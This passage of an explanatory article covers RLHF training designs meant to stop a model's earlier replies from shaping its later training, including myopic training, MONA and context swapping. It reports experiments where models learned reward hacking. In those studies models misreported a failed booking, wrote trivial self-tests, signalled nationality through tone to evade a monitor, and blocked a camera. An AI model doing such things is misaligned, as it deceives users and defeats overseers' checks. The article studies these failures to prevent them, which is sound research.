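# Training designs that stop a model's earlier answers from shaping its later training contexts

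## How can a model's earlier answers change what it is trained on later?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model using people's judgements of what it writes. A language model is first trained only to continue text, which makes it a poor conversation partner, so developers train it further. People, or a second model that imitates their ratings, rate its replies, and an algorithm changes the language model to produce more replies like those rated highly. OpenAI used this method for ChatGPT in 2022, and later developers have built on it.

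Ratings only approximate what the developers want, so a reply can earn a higher rating without being better. In a conversation, each reply also becomes part of the context for later ones. An early answer can change the user's mood, beliefs or standards, and the same user then writes the next message and rates the next answer. Researchers have proposed four training designs that block some of this influence: ending the episode after every turn, swapping learners between conversations, training on fixed conversation openings that people wrote, and a scheme called decoupled approval. These designs differ in what they prevent and in their drawbacks because each interrupts the training loop at a different point.

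### The loop for a single reply

The context (or prefix) is everything in the conversation before the reply in question, including the user's latest message. Researchers treat the model as a policy, a rule that gives each possible reply a probability in each context. Training draws one reply from those probabilities and obtains a rating for it, either from a user who clicks thumbs up or down, or from a reward model, which is a program that developers have fitted to many human comparisons. One reply together with its rating makes a turn. Then comes the update. In the simplest algorithm of this family, known as REINFORCE, it has the form

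$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; (r - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

where $x$ is the context, $y$ the reply, $r$ the rating, $b$ a baseline such as the average rating, and $\theta$ the model's parameters. The gradient on the right is the direction in which to move the parameters to make $y$ more likely after $x$. The bracket sets the sign and size of the step: a reply that scored above the baseline becomes more likely, and one that scored below it becomes less likely.

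In standard RLHF, the loop stops there. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) lists this among the main differences from ordinary reinforcement learning: prompts come from a dataset, the model's completion does not determine the next prompt, and each episode is one prompt and one completion. (An episode is the stretch of interaction over which an algorithm adds up rewards and credits them to the model's choices.) The usual example is InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the model receives a random customer prompt and writes one response of at most a thousand tokens (word fragments), the reward model scores it, and the episode ends.

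This kind of problem is called a contextual bandit, after the slot machine. The learner receives a context, chooses one action, gets a reward, and then receives a new context that doesn't depend on that action. This last condition matters most because it prevents the learner from getting easier contexts through its own actions. It can raise its score only by giving better replies, or at least replies that the rater scores higher.

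### Where the contexts come from in a conversation

In a conversation the condition fails. Lang, Calandriello and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, write the next state of a dialogue as the old conversation joined to the model's reply and the user's answer to it:

$$x_{t+1} = (x_t,\; y_t,\; u_{t+1})$$

The model wrote $y_t$, and the user wrote $u_{t+1}$ after reading $y_t$. Both additions depend on the policy.

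A dataset can have several turns without the model's earlier answers affecting its later inputs. *Beyond Single-Turn* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2025) separates static settings, where the conversation histories are fixed in advance, from interactive ones, where the next input depends on the model's response. It places MT-Bench, a test of 80 two-turn dialogues, mostly on the static side. The second question in each dialogue is the same whatever the model answered to the first.

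When people collect training data through live conversations with a model, its earlier answers can become part of the prompts it is later trained on. In the usual practice, as Lambert describes it, where labellers judge every response, the conversation continues with the answer they preferred, and each turn becomes a separate training prompt. A five-turn conversation yields five prompts, and four of them contain text written by the model or an earlier version of it. The algorithm treats the five as unrelated bandit problems, even though the data was collected interactively. Developers also collect preferences in rounds, because data from the current family of models works better than data from other models, so one version's replies appear in the next version's training prompts.

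*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) proposes a method that links a model's replies more closely to its later training by using users' follow-up messages as the training signal instead of explicit ratings. Each follow-up is both feedback on the previous reply and part of the context for the next one, so a reply that changes the follow-up changes both the feedback and the context.

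*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) introduced the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for a change in a learner's inputs that the learner's own outputs cause. A crash-prediction program trained on summer data faces a distributional shift when it is used on snowy roads, but its outputs did not cause that shift. A news recommender does cause its own shift if its inflammatory articles drive away moderate readers or change what the remaining readers want to click. Krueger and colleagues stress that such shifts can be harmless or even intended. For example, a good collision alarm changes how people drive, which makes its predictions false. Similarly, a clear explanation in a chat changes the user's next question, an effect nobody would want to train away.

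There is a serious argument for letting training use the dependence between turns. Lang and colleagues point out that a rater often cannot judge a reply until the conversation has continued. If a user's question leaves out something essential, a direct answer looks more helpful than a request for details, yet the request may lead to a much better answer one turn later. They therefore collect one preference between two whole conversations and train every reply on the final outcome. Any design that removes the dependence between turns loses this benefit. However, training on the final outcome can reward a remark that makes the user easier to please as well as a useful question.

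So a conversation raises two separate matters. One is which contexts the training data contains, and there the model's earlier answers leave their mark however the algorithm assigns credit. The other is which ratings count towards which reply. For the second, the usual device is a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which sets the weight of later ratings in the credit for the present reply:

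$$G_t = r_t + \gamma\, r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

With $\gamma = 1$, each reply receives credit for everything that follows it, while with $\gamma = 0$ it receives only its own rating, which is myopic training. A myopic algorithm can still train on contexts that the model's earlier replies have changed.

### Two routes to an undeserved rating

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) analyses problems of this kind with diagrams in which an arrow means that one thing can affect another. Influencing something can help a learner obtain reward only if that thing lies on a chain of arrows from the learner's action to its reward. Such a chain shows that the influence could help, but whether it does depends on the probabilities and rewards involved. In a rated conversation, two such chains do not pass through the quality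 of the reply.

In cross-turn influence, a reply changes the user or the conversation, and that change affects the ratings of later replies. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) give a toy example in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. An AI system can expose a user, Bob, to conspiracy theories. Bob dislikes the first exposure and scores it at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he scores each later one at +100. Three exposures therefore total +100. For any horizon longer than two steps, the policy that maximises the sum of Bob's ratings, each given from his state of mind at the time, is to convert him and keep showing him conspiracy theories, although he would never have agreed to this beforehand.

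In same-turn influence, a reply raises the rating recorded in its own turn without being a better reply, so no later turn is needed. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes training Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down signals from simulated users. In one environment, a user confided a temptation such as drug use to a chatbot therapist. The conversation lasted a single reply, so the model could not benefit from later ratings, but it still learned to encourage the harmful behaviour when the user would reward that. In another environment, a flight booking failed out of the user's sight, and the model learned to report that it had succeeded.

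The same experiments include a cross-turn case. Simulated users, all played by language models, asked whether they should try something harmful for the first time, acted on the advice, and then rated the rest of the conversation. The simulation gave those who went ahead a pleasant experience, which could raise their later ratings, and the model learned to leave out the drawbacks. Williams and colleagues call this set-up unrealistic. The results are good evidence that training finds both routes where they exist, but they provide little evidence of how often the routes exist with real users.

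Some same-turn influence is tampering, which means changing the process that produces the feedback instead of doing the task better. Everitt and colleagues distinguish tampering from gaming a flawed reward. Flattering a vain rater is gaming because it exploits an existing weakness, whereas persuading the rater to read the rating scale differently is tampering because it changes how the reply is measured. The two are hard to distinguish in chat, since both use words to influence a person. The person the reply addresses is usually also the one who rates it. Lambert mentions a precaution, inspired by a question from the researcher John Schulman, of having someone other than the prompt's author rate the answers to discourage sycophancy. He adds that this makes multi-turn collection impractical, because the conversation has to continue in real time.

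### Present, hidden and revealed incentives

Training may not produce a behaviour even if that behaviour would raise the score. Krueger and colleagues say an incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would increase performance. The incentive is revealed if a learner with enough capacity and training experience would come to show the behaviour more often than chance, and hidden otherwise. They add that a learner may fail to pursue even a revealed incentive, through lack of data, lack of capacity or bad luck.

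A classifier would score higher on a test if it overfitted by memorising the answers, but developers hide this incentive by keeping the test data out of training. Myopic training hides the incentive to influence later turns in the same way. Softening up a user still raises later ratings, but the update for the earlier reply leaves those ratings out.

In the experiments of Williams and colleagues, models probably had an incentive to influence later turns that they did not learn to act on. Williams and colleagues trained over horizons of up to ten steps, where such influence should be rewarded most, and saw no significant increase in harmful behaviour compared with horizons of one or two steps. They attribute this to unstable training and expect better optimisers to change the result. If they are right, the result offers little reassurance.

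A hidden incentive still exists, and a seemingly harmless change can reveal it. Krueger and colleagues showed in toy environments that adding an outer loop, a slower process that selects among several learners, can reveal the incentive to influence the future even though each learner trains myopically and the reward is unchanged. So it matters whether a design removes an incentive or only hides it.

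Krueger and colleagues also note in a footnote that a learner with no incentive to change people's preferences differs from one with an incentive to preserve them. The first will still change people incidentally, for instance by giving them a good argument, which is usually what one wants. The second has a reason to keep good arguments away from them.

Everitt and colleagues show the difference in a small simulated world where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid. The reward function mistakenly rewards rocks until the agent passes the user, who corrects the function. Two agents could both plan with their current reward function but behave differently. The first takes into account that a corrected function would change its later actions, so it has an incentive to keep the function as it is. It avoids the user and gathers rocks. The second plans as if its later actions will serve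 the current function whatever happens. It has no incentive to protect or alter the function, so it neither avoids the user nor interferes, and it ends up gathering diamonds as intended.

Carroll and colleagues describe a similar problem with human users, which arises from a remedy that seems natural: learning what a user wants at the outset and scoring everything afterwards by that standard. Their example is a therapy chatbot for a man called Charlie, who at first endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. A chatbot trained to satisfy Charlie's initial preferences will keep encouraging those patterns, even if he was bound to question them later. Freezing the user's standards removes the reward for changing them, but it rewards behaviour that only Charlie's earlier self would have approved.

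### Two turns, three first replies

This example uses invented numbers to illustrate the two routes. A user asks a chat model for help with a cover letter and rates each reply from 0 to 1. The conversation has two turns, and the model can open in one of three ways.

The plain reply is a decent draft, worth 0.6. The softening reply is a slightly weaker draft, worth 0.5, with added talk that makes the user easier to please. The pressing reply is a poor draft, worth 0.3, that pressures the user for a good rating. This pressure adds 0.5 to any rating recorded in turn 1, whichever reply the rating is for. The second reply has the same quality in every case, but the user rates it 0.9 after a softening first reply and 0.5 after a plain or pressing one.

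| First reply | Worth in turn 1 | Recorded in turn 1 | Recorded in turn 2 | Recorded total | Total by the user's original standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Softening | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Pressing | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 0.8 |

Suppose the model initially chooses each opening a third of the time, and the baseline $b$ is the average score. If training credits the first reply with both ratings, the average is about 1.27. Softening scores 0.13 above it, pressing 0.03 above, and plain 0.17 below. The first updates make plain rarer, and if training continues, softening comes to dominate because its total of 1.4 is the highest. This is cross-turn influence, since softening scores 0.1 lower than plain in turn 1 but leads to a score 0.4 higher in turn 2.

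If training credits the first reply with its own rating alone, the average is about 0.63. Softening is now 0.13 below average, so the incentive that drove the first result is hidden. Pressing is 0.17 above average, so the model learns to press. By the user's original standard, the model has moved from the second-best opening to the worst. Plain scores 0.2 less than pressing under either rule because turn 2 brings 0.5 after both, so no discount factor could put plain ahead.

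Plain scores highest only on the true values, with 0.6 against 0.5 and 0.3. "True" here means the rating the user would have given before the conversation began and without pressure, and the example stipulates that this is the standard that counts. Carroll and colleagues argue that with real people somebody has to choose the standard, because the mathematics does not determine it. If the softened user is glad to have become less demanding, there is a case for treating 1.4 as the correct total.

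Each of the four designs breaks a different causal link in this example. Per-turn episode resets keep the second rating from counting toward the first reply, so training credits softening with only 0.5. Context swapping moves each learner to a different conversation after every turn, so the learner doesn't receive the later ratings that its own reply raised. Fixed human-written prefixes keep the model's reply from shaping the next context, because people wrote the whole conversation before the reply being trained. Decoupled approval has the user rate one reply while another, sampled independently from the model, enters the conversation, so the pressure a reply puts on the rater doesn't affect that reply's own rating.

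## Does ending the episode after every turn remove the incentive to influence later turns?

Ending the episode after every turn can mean either of two changes to training. A credit reset, or myopic training, gives each reply credit only for its own rating. A context reset draws the next context from a source that the model's last reply could not have changed. Standard RLHF on single replies does both, so people seldom need to distinguish them. In a conversation, though, developers can reset the credit but let the conversation continue.

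A context reset is a stronger measure than a credit reset alone, which hides the incentive to influence later turns without removing it. If neither the next context nor the next user depends on the current reply, that reply can't raise later ratings, however the algorithm assigns credit. Counting later ratings towards the reply would only add noise.

### Sparrow trains on its own conversations

In the training of Sparrow, a chat agent that DeepMind built in 2022 to answer factual questions, credit resets after each turn, but the conversation carries over. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, started from Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model, and collected two kinds of human judgement. In one task, raters chose the best of several possible next statements in a conversation. In the other, they tried to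 talk the model into breaking a particular rule, such as the rule against offering financial advice. The researchers fitted reward models to these judgements and used the reward models' scores in reinforcement learning.

The training loop works as follows.

1. The program fills a buffer with opening contexts. Some are questions from a dataset, some are human conversations cut off at a random point, and some are hostile questions that another language model wrote.
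2. It draws one context and adds a prompt for the role Sparrow has to play: the user, the agent, or the writer of a search query.
3. Sparrow writes one statement, and the reward models score it. The episode ends there.
4. If the statement has a valid format and its reward clears a minimum threshold, the program adds it to the context and puts the longer conversation back into the buffer. Conversations can grow to 12 statements. After a search query, the program also adds what Google returned.
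5. The update uses that one reward to change the parameters, in the same form as the REINFORCE rule in the previous section.

Sparrow writes everything after the opening of a dialogue, including the user's lines, and a statement rewarded in one episode can become part of the context in another. Glaese and colleagues contrast this with the work of Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, also from 2022, who trained on single continuations of dialogues they had already collected. In that design, the model's reply is rewarded and then discarded, so no context in the training run depends on it. This effectively resets the context within the run, although the stored dialogues contain replies by earlier models.

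A little calculus shows what the difference amounts to. Glaese and colleagues write their objective as the average reward of a statement over a distribution of contexts, and they treat that distribution as given. But the buffer fills up with Sparrow's own statements, so the distribution depends on the parameters $\theta$ as well. Let $D_\theta(c)$ be the probability of drawing context $c$, and let $V_\theta(c)$ be the average reward of the model's replies in that context. A small change in the parameters then affects the overall average in two ways:

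$$\nabla_\theta \sum_c D_\theta(c)\,V_\theta(c) \;=\; \underbrace{\sum_c D_\theta(c)\,\nabla_\theta V_\theta(c)}_{\text{better-scoring replies in the same contexts}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_c V_\theta(c)\,\nabla_\theta D_\theta(c)}_{\text{more contexts where replies score well}}$$

Sparrow's update follows only the left-hand sum, because each reward affects only the statement that earned it. The right-hand sum is the credit for cross-turn influence, which the credit reset drops. In Bai and colleagues' set-up, the right-hand sum is already zero, because nothing the learner does during the run changes $D$.

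Because each episode ends after one statement, training doesn't push Sparrow towards statements that make later ones easier to score. But Sparrow still trains in whatever contexts its earlier statements produce. If a model trained this way happens to flatter people in its opening replies, for reasons unrelated to later ratings, it will learn second replies that suit flattered people.

### What the reward threshold lets through

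A minimum reward is a sensible filter, because without one the buffer would fill up with bad conversations. But it is also another way that reward affects training, and a credit reset doesn't remove it.

The cover-letter example from the previous section shows what can go wrong when the filter uses recorded ratings. Suppose the threshold is 0.55. The plain reply, rated 0.6, enters the buffer. So does the pressing reply, because the user's recorded rating is 0.8, although the draft is worth only 0.3. The softening reply, at 0.5, stays out. Later training therefore includes pressured conversations but not softened ones.

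If the threshold drops to 0.5, all three openings pass. Second replies score 0.5 on average after a plain opening and 0.9 after a softening one. If individual scores vary by up to 0.1 around those averages, about half of the second replies in plain conversations fall below the threshold, while all of those in softened conversations pass. Softened conversations then reach a third turn about twice as often as plain ones. This selection can compound, because in a conversation that grows to 12 statements, every statement Sparrow added has passed the threshold.

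Extra practice in softened conversations doesn't give the model credit for softening, but it may still make softening more common. That depends partly on the baseline, the number that training subtracts from each reward. If the baseline is one average for all contexts, almost any reply in a softened conversation scores above it and becomes more likely, including replies that continue the softening. Sparrow's baseline is a learned prediction of the reward based on the whole context, so a reply in an easy conversation has to beat a higher baseline. This should block most of the effect if the prediction is good. Raters got Sparrow to break its rules in only 8% of the conversations where they tried, but that figure doesn't show whether its early statements made later ones easier to score.

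### Letting the overseer look ahead

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, proposed a way to keep the credit reset and still reward a reply for the good it does later. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, and the work comes from Google DeepMind. Training still credits each step only with its own reward, but the reward now has two parts:

$$r_{\text{MONA}} = r^I + r^A$$

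Here $r^I$ is the instantaneous reward for what the step achieved, and $r^A$ is the approval, an overseer's estimate of how much the step improves the prospects for the rest of the task. A step ends when the model receives a reward or a response from its environment, so in a chat one step is one turn. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a model learns to plan because later rewards reinforce earlier actions, but under MONA the overseer has to provide the foresight.

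Reward hacking is behaviour that earns a high reward but that the designers would reject if they understood it. Farquhar and colleagues distinguish single-step hacking, where one bad action earns a high reward, from multi-step hacking, where two or more steps earn a high total reward only in combination. In the cover-letter example, pressing is single-step hacking and softening is multi-step. MONA targets only the multi-step kind, and Farquhar and colleagues say it can't fix sycophancy, where a chatbot tells users what they already believe.

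The MONA paper supports this with a short proof that uses the arrow diagrams from the previous section. In ordinary reinforcement learning, chains of arrows run from an action through every later state to every later reward. Under MONA, later rewards don't count for the present action, so the only remaining chains run through the present step to that step's reward and approval. The proof also shows that the agent still has an incentive to make the overseer believe that its action will turn out well.

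For chatbots, MONA differs little from ordinary practice. David Lindner, one of its developers, told the podcast host Daniel Filan in 2025 that RLHF as currently done "is kind of MONA already", because people typically optimise for a single response. A rater who rates a reply higher because they expect it to help later is giving non-myopic approval.

### Three test settings

In their main comparisons, Farquhar and colleagues used the same rewards for ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA. The two methods differed only in whether rewards from later steps were also used to train earlier steps.

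Two of the settings used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google language model, and had two steps each. In the first, Test-driven Development, the model wrote ten test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another language model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how thoroughly they covered the problem. The code was scored on the share of the model's own tests it passed. Both scores ranged from 0 to 1. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write very easy tests. Asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and then submitted code that returned its input unchanged. The model trained this way scored higher than MONA in training but lower on held-out tests, and this pattern held across ten random seeds. Writing easy tests has the same structure as softening, since in both cases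 an early output makes it easier for a later one to score well.

The second setting, Loan Applications, comes with a known ceiling. The researchers generated fictional applicants so that nationality predicted the correct decision every time and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. The model first summarised an application, and a monitor penalised any reference to nationality. It then accepted or rejected the applicant from the summary alone, for +1 if it was right and −1 if it was wrong. A model that ignores nationality and always follows cash flow earns on average

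$$0.7 \times 1 + 0.3 \times (-1) = 0.4$$

MONA reached roughly that level. Ordinary reinforcement learning went well beyond it, and the monitor gave its summaries almost no penalty. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, the ordinary model's score dropped sharply, while the MONA model's barely changed. The ordinary model had learned to convey nationality through tone, describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one.

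Camera Dropbox, the third setting, is a small grid in which an agent should push one box into a hole. It earns 1 for each box and loses 0.01 for each move. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then score with both. The researchers added an explicit approval signal, calculated from a policy that does the task properly, and varied how many steps of future reward the agent took into account, from 1 (MONA) to the full 50. The agent never blocked the camera with a one-step horizon but learned to with long horizons. MONA also steers what an agent tries, so an agent might avoid cheating only because it never discovered how. However, when a neural-network version started from a policy that always cheated, MONA training removed the cheating.

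These results are good evidence that not crediting earlier steps for later rewards stops multi-step hacking where ordinary training produces it, since the rewards were otherwise identical. How well the results apply to real systems is less clear. The researchers told Gemini to behave like a "bad programmer" so that training had room to improve it. Lindner told Filan that nobody would build a coding agent this way, and that a realistic demonstration was the follow-up work he most wanted. In a fourth setting, reported in an appendix, two agents took part in a series of auctions. Farquhar and colleagues expected ordinary reinforcement learning to teach the agents to collude. The agents tried colluding, sometimes by hiding signals in their bids, but then returned to normal bidding, so MONA had no lasting collusion to prevent.

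Filan also asked why the MONA model didn't write trivial tests in the first step, since they are still correct and should earn full marks. Lindner answered that the scoring model probably scored thorough tests slightly higher, even though its instructions mentioned only validity and correctness, and that nothing in MONA pushed the model towards trivial ones. His team hadn't run the version that rewards correctness alone. A credit reset removes the reward for setting up a later gain but doesn't penalise the set-up, so if the overseer is indifferent, the outcome depends on what the model tends to do anyway.

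He raised a similar question about the loans. MONA keeps the second step's reward from training the first step, but the second step still starts from a summary the model wrote. Summaries might carry traces of nationality by accident, and the second step is rewarded for picking them up. Lindner guessed that the training was too weak to find such traces and said this could still happen with harder optimisation. If so, the model would use nationality without ever having learned to hide it. The earlier output would then cause harm by shaping the later context, even though the first step gets no credit for the second step's reward.

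### Why the forecast must not wait for the outcome

The overseer's approval has to be a prediction. Farquhar and colleagues insist that it must not depend on what happened after the action, because an overseer who scores the action after seeing the result lets later events affect its reward, which ending the episode after every turn was meant to prevent.

A milder version of this in the loan setting passed the summary to a frozen copy of the model and used the copy's decision as the approval, instead of judging the summary itself. The model being trained could no longer coordinate with its later self, but it could still influence the copy. It again learned to signal nationality through the summary's tone, and the copy's decisions followed the tone. The copy had never trained on this task, but tone could still sway it, as it can sway a person.

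Suppose the cover-letter example has a fourth opening, the asking reply, in which the model asks which job the letter is for. The user rates it 0.2 because it contains no draft, but it leads to a second reply worth 1.0. The table shows the credit each opening receives under three rules. In the middle column, the overseer adds a forecast of how good the second reply will be by the user's original standard. In the last column, the overseer waits and adds the second reply's actual rating.

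| First reply | Own rating only | Own rating plus forecast | Own rating plus observed second rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Softening | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Pressing | 0.8 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Asking | 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

When each answer is credited only with its own rating, softening ranks below plain, as the credit reset intends. But asking ranks last, even though it is the best of the four openings by the user's original standard. Adding the forecast corrects asking's low ranking and keeps softening below plain. Waiting for the observed rating instead makes softening rank first again.

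Pressing beats plain in every column because it raises the rating of its own turn. The table's assumption of a single combined rating favors the forecast, because the pressure then counts only once. If the same user records the forecast as a separate rating, the pressure adds another 0.5 and pressing reaches 1.8.

### Can a forecast be fooled in advance?

Richard Ngo raised an objection to myopic training in 2020 that Filan also put to Lindner. He argued that an overseer who forecasts well judges a step by imagining its outcome, and an imagined outcome can be as misleading as a real one. In his example, an AI writes the first paragraph of a book. The overseer expects the finished book to sell but doesn't realise it will be propaganda for AI, and so approves the first step of a long bad plan.

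Lindner accepted that a perfectly optimised MONA agent could behave like this, but argued that training is unlikely to find such behaviour. The first steps of a reward hack usually look odd for the task, so an overseer would score them lower than sensible steps, and a model that starts without such a plan would get no push towards one. Filan then described a hypothetical case where the push does exist. An AI that makes chemicals happens on one that leaves people slightly woozy and pleased, and the overseer approves it now because they foresee that they will approve of it later. Lindner had no answer to the case as described, and said the question was how often such cases come up.

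Their exchange narrowed the dispute to one danger, an overseer who correctly predicts the high later reward but can't tell that the route to it is bad. An overseer who doesn't foresee the reward won't approve the step that sets it up, and neither will one who sees both the reward and how it comes about. Lindner thought the dangerous combination unlikely for a person thinking a plan through, and more likely for something like a prediction market, where some traders may notice that a trick will earn a high reward without anyone flagging it as a trick.

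That combination seems less unusual for chatbots than Lindner suggests. Suppose a company fits a reward model to past conversations and the satisfaction scores that users gave at the end. The reward model can learn that friendly, flattering openings precede high scores, even if the data don't show why. It would then forecast 0.9 for the second reply after a softening opening, and softening would be back at 1.4. The forecast already reflects the outcomes of thousands of earlier conversations, so no rater has to wait for the outcome of the present one. Farquhar and colleagues allow approval to come from something like a reward model, but they rule out step scores worked out backwards from results, and a satisfaction model is close to that.

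Even with a good forecast, MONA removes only the incentive that training creates. Farquhar and colleagues say that a model may still pursue multi-step hacks for other reasons, such as a character its developers gave it. Krueger and colleagues showed in toy environments that selecting among several myopic learners by their long-run results can bring the incentive back.

### The price of crediting only the present turn

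Under a credit reset, a clarifying question earns only the reward the rater gives it immediately. Sparrow's training partly addresses this with a rule that it should stay on topic, either by giving relevant information or by asking a clarifying question if the user is unclear. But training averages the scores for all 23 rules, so this rule is a small part of the average, and a confident direct answer will often satisfy it too.

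Search queries show this more clearly, because a query helps the user only through the answer that follows. Glaese and colleagues scored each query by itself, though they note that one could also add the reward of the answer it led to. They could leave this out because their reward model had learned from raters who compared finished answers, some of which drew on a search, so the raters' choices also reflected how useful the queries were. When credit is reset after every turn, training can therefore improve queries only as far as the reward model can predict which ones lead to good answers.

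Camera Dropbox gives the most direct measurement of what a model loses without approval. The only positive reward comes when a box drops into the hole, and every earlier move carries a penalty of 0.01, so an agent with a one-step horizon and no approval is not rewarded for walking towards a box. Without approval, agents needed a longer horizon to solve the task at all. With approval, even if it was noisy, agents behaved as intended over a range of horizons that Lindner put at roughly 5 to 15 steps. Agents with shorter horizons were incompetent, and those with longer horizons blocked the camera.

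That range exists because blocking the camera takes more moves than doing the job. Farquhar and colleagues found that when blocking the camera took more boxes, longer horizons were safe. A conversation may have no such range. Asking a question and softening up the user both bring their reward one turn later, so a horizon long enough to credit the question also credits the softening. In the example, a two-turn horizon gives 1.2 to asking and 1.4 to softening.

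A longer horizon also doesn't always make a model better at its task. Farquhar and colleagues give a counterexample with two paths of three steps each. As Lindner recalled the numbers, the rewards are +1, −10 and +100 on one path, and −1, +10 and −100 on the other. An agent that looks one step ahead takes the first path and ends with 91. An agent that looks two steps ahead compares −9 with +9, takes the second path, and ends with −91. So developers can't assume that giving up some safety for a longer horizon will make a model more capable, and they have to test each length.

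The loan experiment may understate how much a credit reset reduces performance. The MONA model's summaries were good enough to reach the 0.4 ceiling, although nothing rewarded it for a useful summary. Lindner told Filan that this worked because the applications were short, with perhaps five to ten relevant facts, and the summaries had no length limit, so the model could repeat almost everything. He expected performance to drop with long applications and short summaries, where the model would have to work out which facts would be useful in the second step.

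A model trained this way can generally learn steps that its overseer recognises as good but would never have thought of, though it is unlikely to learn steps whose value the overseer can't see. Farquhar and colleagues' example of such a hard-to-evaluate step is move 37 in the second game between DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, which baffled top players but turned out to be brilliant. They therefore advise against MONA for present systems, where they think developers can still catch reward hacking by monitoring, and recommend it for later systems whose plans people can't evaluate.

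Filan, who follows computer Go, doubted the example because expert commentators took move 37 seriously as soon as they saw it. To measure how much MONA limits performance, he proposed training a Go program with it, using a good amateur's judgement as the approval, and seeing how far the program surpasses the amateur.

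## What does context swapping add when selection among learners rewards long-term influence?

Developers who use myopic training usually train several models with different settings and keep the one that performs best. This selection can reward effects that the individual training updates ignored. If one model happens to put its users in a generous mood, its later ratings go up, and it looks better than a model that doesn't.

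Context swapping, which moves each learner to a new environment after every step, is meant to stop a learner's earlier answers from shaping its later training contexts. Krueger and colleagues proposed it. It worked in two tiny test environments but failed in a simulated news service.

### How population-based training selects learners

The outer loop in most of these experiments is population-based training, a DeepMind method for tuning hyperparameters. These are settings that a model doesn't learn from its data, such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each update. *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues, 2017) describes a loop with four steps.

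1. Several learners start with different random weights and settings, and train in parallel with ordinary gradient updates.
2. From time to time, the program measures how well each learner performs.
3. A learner that lags behind discards its own weights and settings and copies those of a better one. This step is called "exploit".
4. The program changes the copied settings at random, a step called "explore", and training resumes.

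The performance measure in step 2 can differ from the quantity that the gradient updates improve. Jaderberg and colleagues illustrate this with a toy problem. The goal is to maximise $1.2 - (\theta_0^2 + \theta_1^2)$, with both numbers starting at 0.9, but one learner's settings let it shrink only $\theta_0$ and the other's only $\theta_1$. Alone, each learner ends at about 0.4, because the number it can't change still subtracts 0.81. If the outer loop lets the learners copy each other's weights and change settings midway, training can shrink both numbers and approach 1.2, even though neither learner's updates follow that goal.

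Selecting among learners in an outer loop can restore what the learners' own updates leave out. This is useful when the omission is accidental, but it can also bring back something developers left out on purpose, such as the incentive for long-term influence in myopic training.

Every $T$ training steps (the interval), Krueger and colleagues replace the worst 20% of learners with copies of the best 20% and slightly change every learner's settings. Many tuning methods pass on only the settings, but population-based training also passes on the weights, many times in a single run. It can therefore select a behaviour directly even if no setting controls it.

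Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023) gives a simplified example. Suppose 1,000 agents each play 100 games of StarCraft, learning as they go, and the developers keep the agent that does best in the last game. This selection would favour an agent that did worse in earlier games in order to do better in the last one, even though the developers think of each game as a separate episode. Carlsmith therefore distinguishes what developers call an episode from the period over which training pushes a model to optimise. An outer loop, such as this selection step, can lengthen that period without anyone deciding to lengthen the episode. He warns that editing past rewards could have a similar effect, because a model might learn to protect its rewards from later changes.

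### A prisoner's dilemma against one's own past

Krueger and colleagues built two "unit tests", environments so simple that a learner should act on any incentive its training reveals. In each, a learner can make a small sacrifice now for a larger gain later, and it passes if it does not.

The reinforcement-learning test is a variant of the prisoner's dilemma in which the learner plays against its own previous move. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The rewards in this variant are as follows.

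| | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected on the last step | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated on the last step | 1/2 | 0 |

In both rows, cooperating earns 1/2 less than defecting, so a learner that counts only the present reward should defect. But cooperating now moves the next step to the lower row, where every reward is higher by 1. A learner that cooperates with probability $p$ earns $(p-1)/2$ a step on average, from −1/2 if it always defects to 0 if it always cooperates, so more cooperation means more reward in the long run.

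Despite the names, defecting is the desired behaviour in this test. Cooperating stands for any action that changes the environment to make later rewards easier to get, which myopic training is supposed to discourage.

A single number determines the learner's probability of defecting, and the learner can't see its previous move. It trains with REINFORCE and a discount factor of zero. Population-based training adjusts the learning rate and ranks learners by their reward on the last step of each interval.

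The other test is a prediction problem with no inputs. At every step, the learner predicts two random numbers, both zero on average, and the penalty is the squared error. Predicting zero for both gives the lowest expected penalty on the present step. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for one particular number, the other will be exactly zero on the next step. Predicting slightly above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the present penalty and removes the variance of the other number from the next one, so it lowers the total whenever that variance exceeds 0.25.

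Without an outer loop, learners passed both tests almost every time. Krueger and colleagues compared populations of 10, 100 and 1,000 learners under population-based training, and the large populations often failed. Failure was more common in larger populations, which are more likely to contain an unusual learner with good long-run results. It was also more common when the outer loop ran at shorter intervals, because it had more chances to copy such a learner.

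### Why one learner's defection doesn't spread

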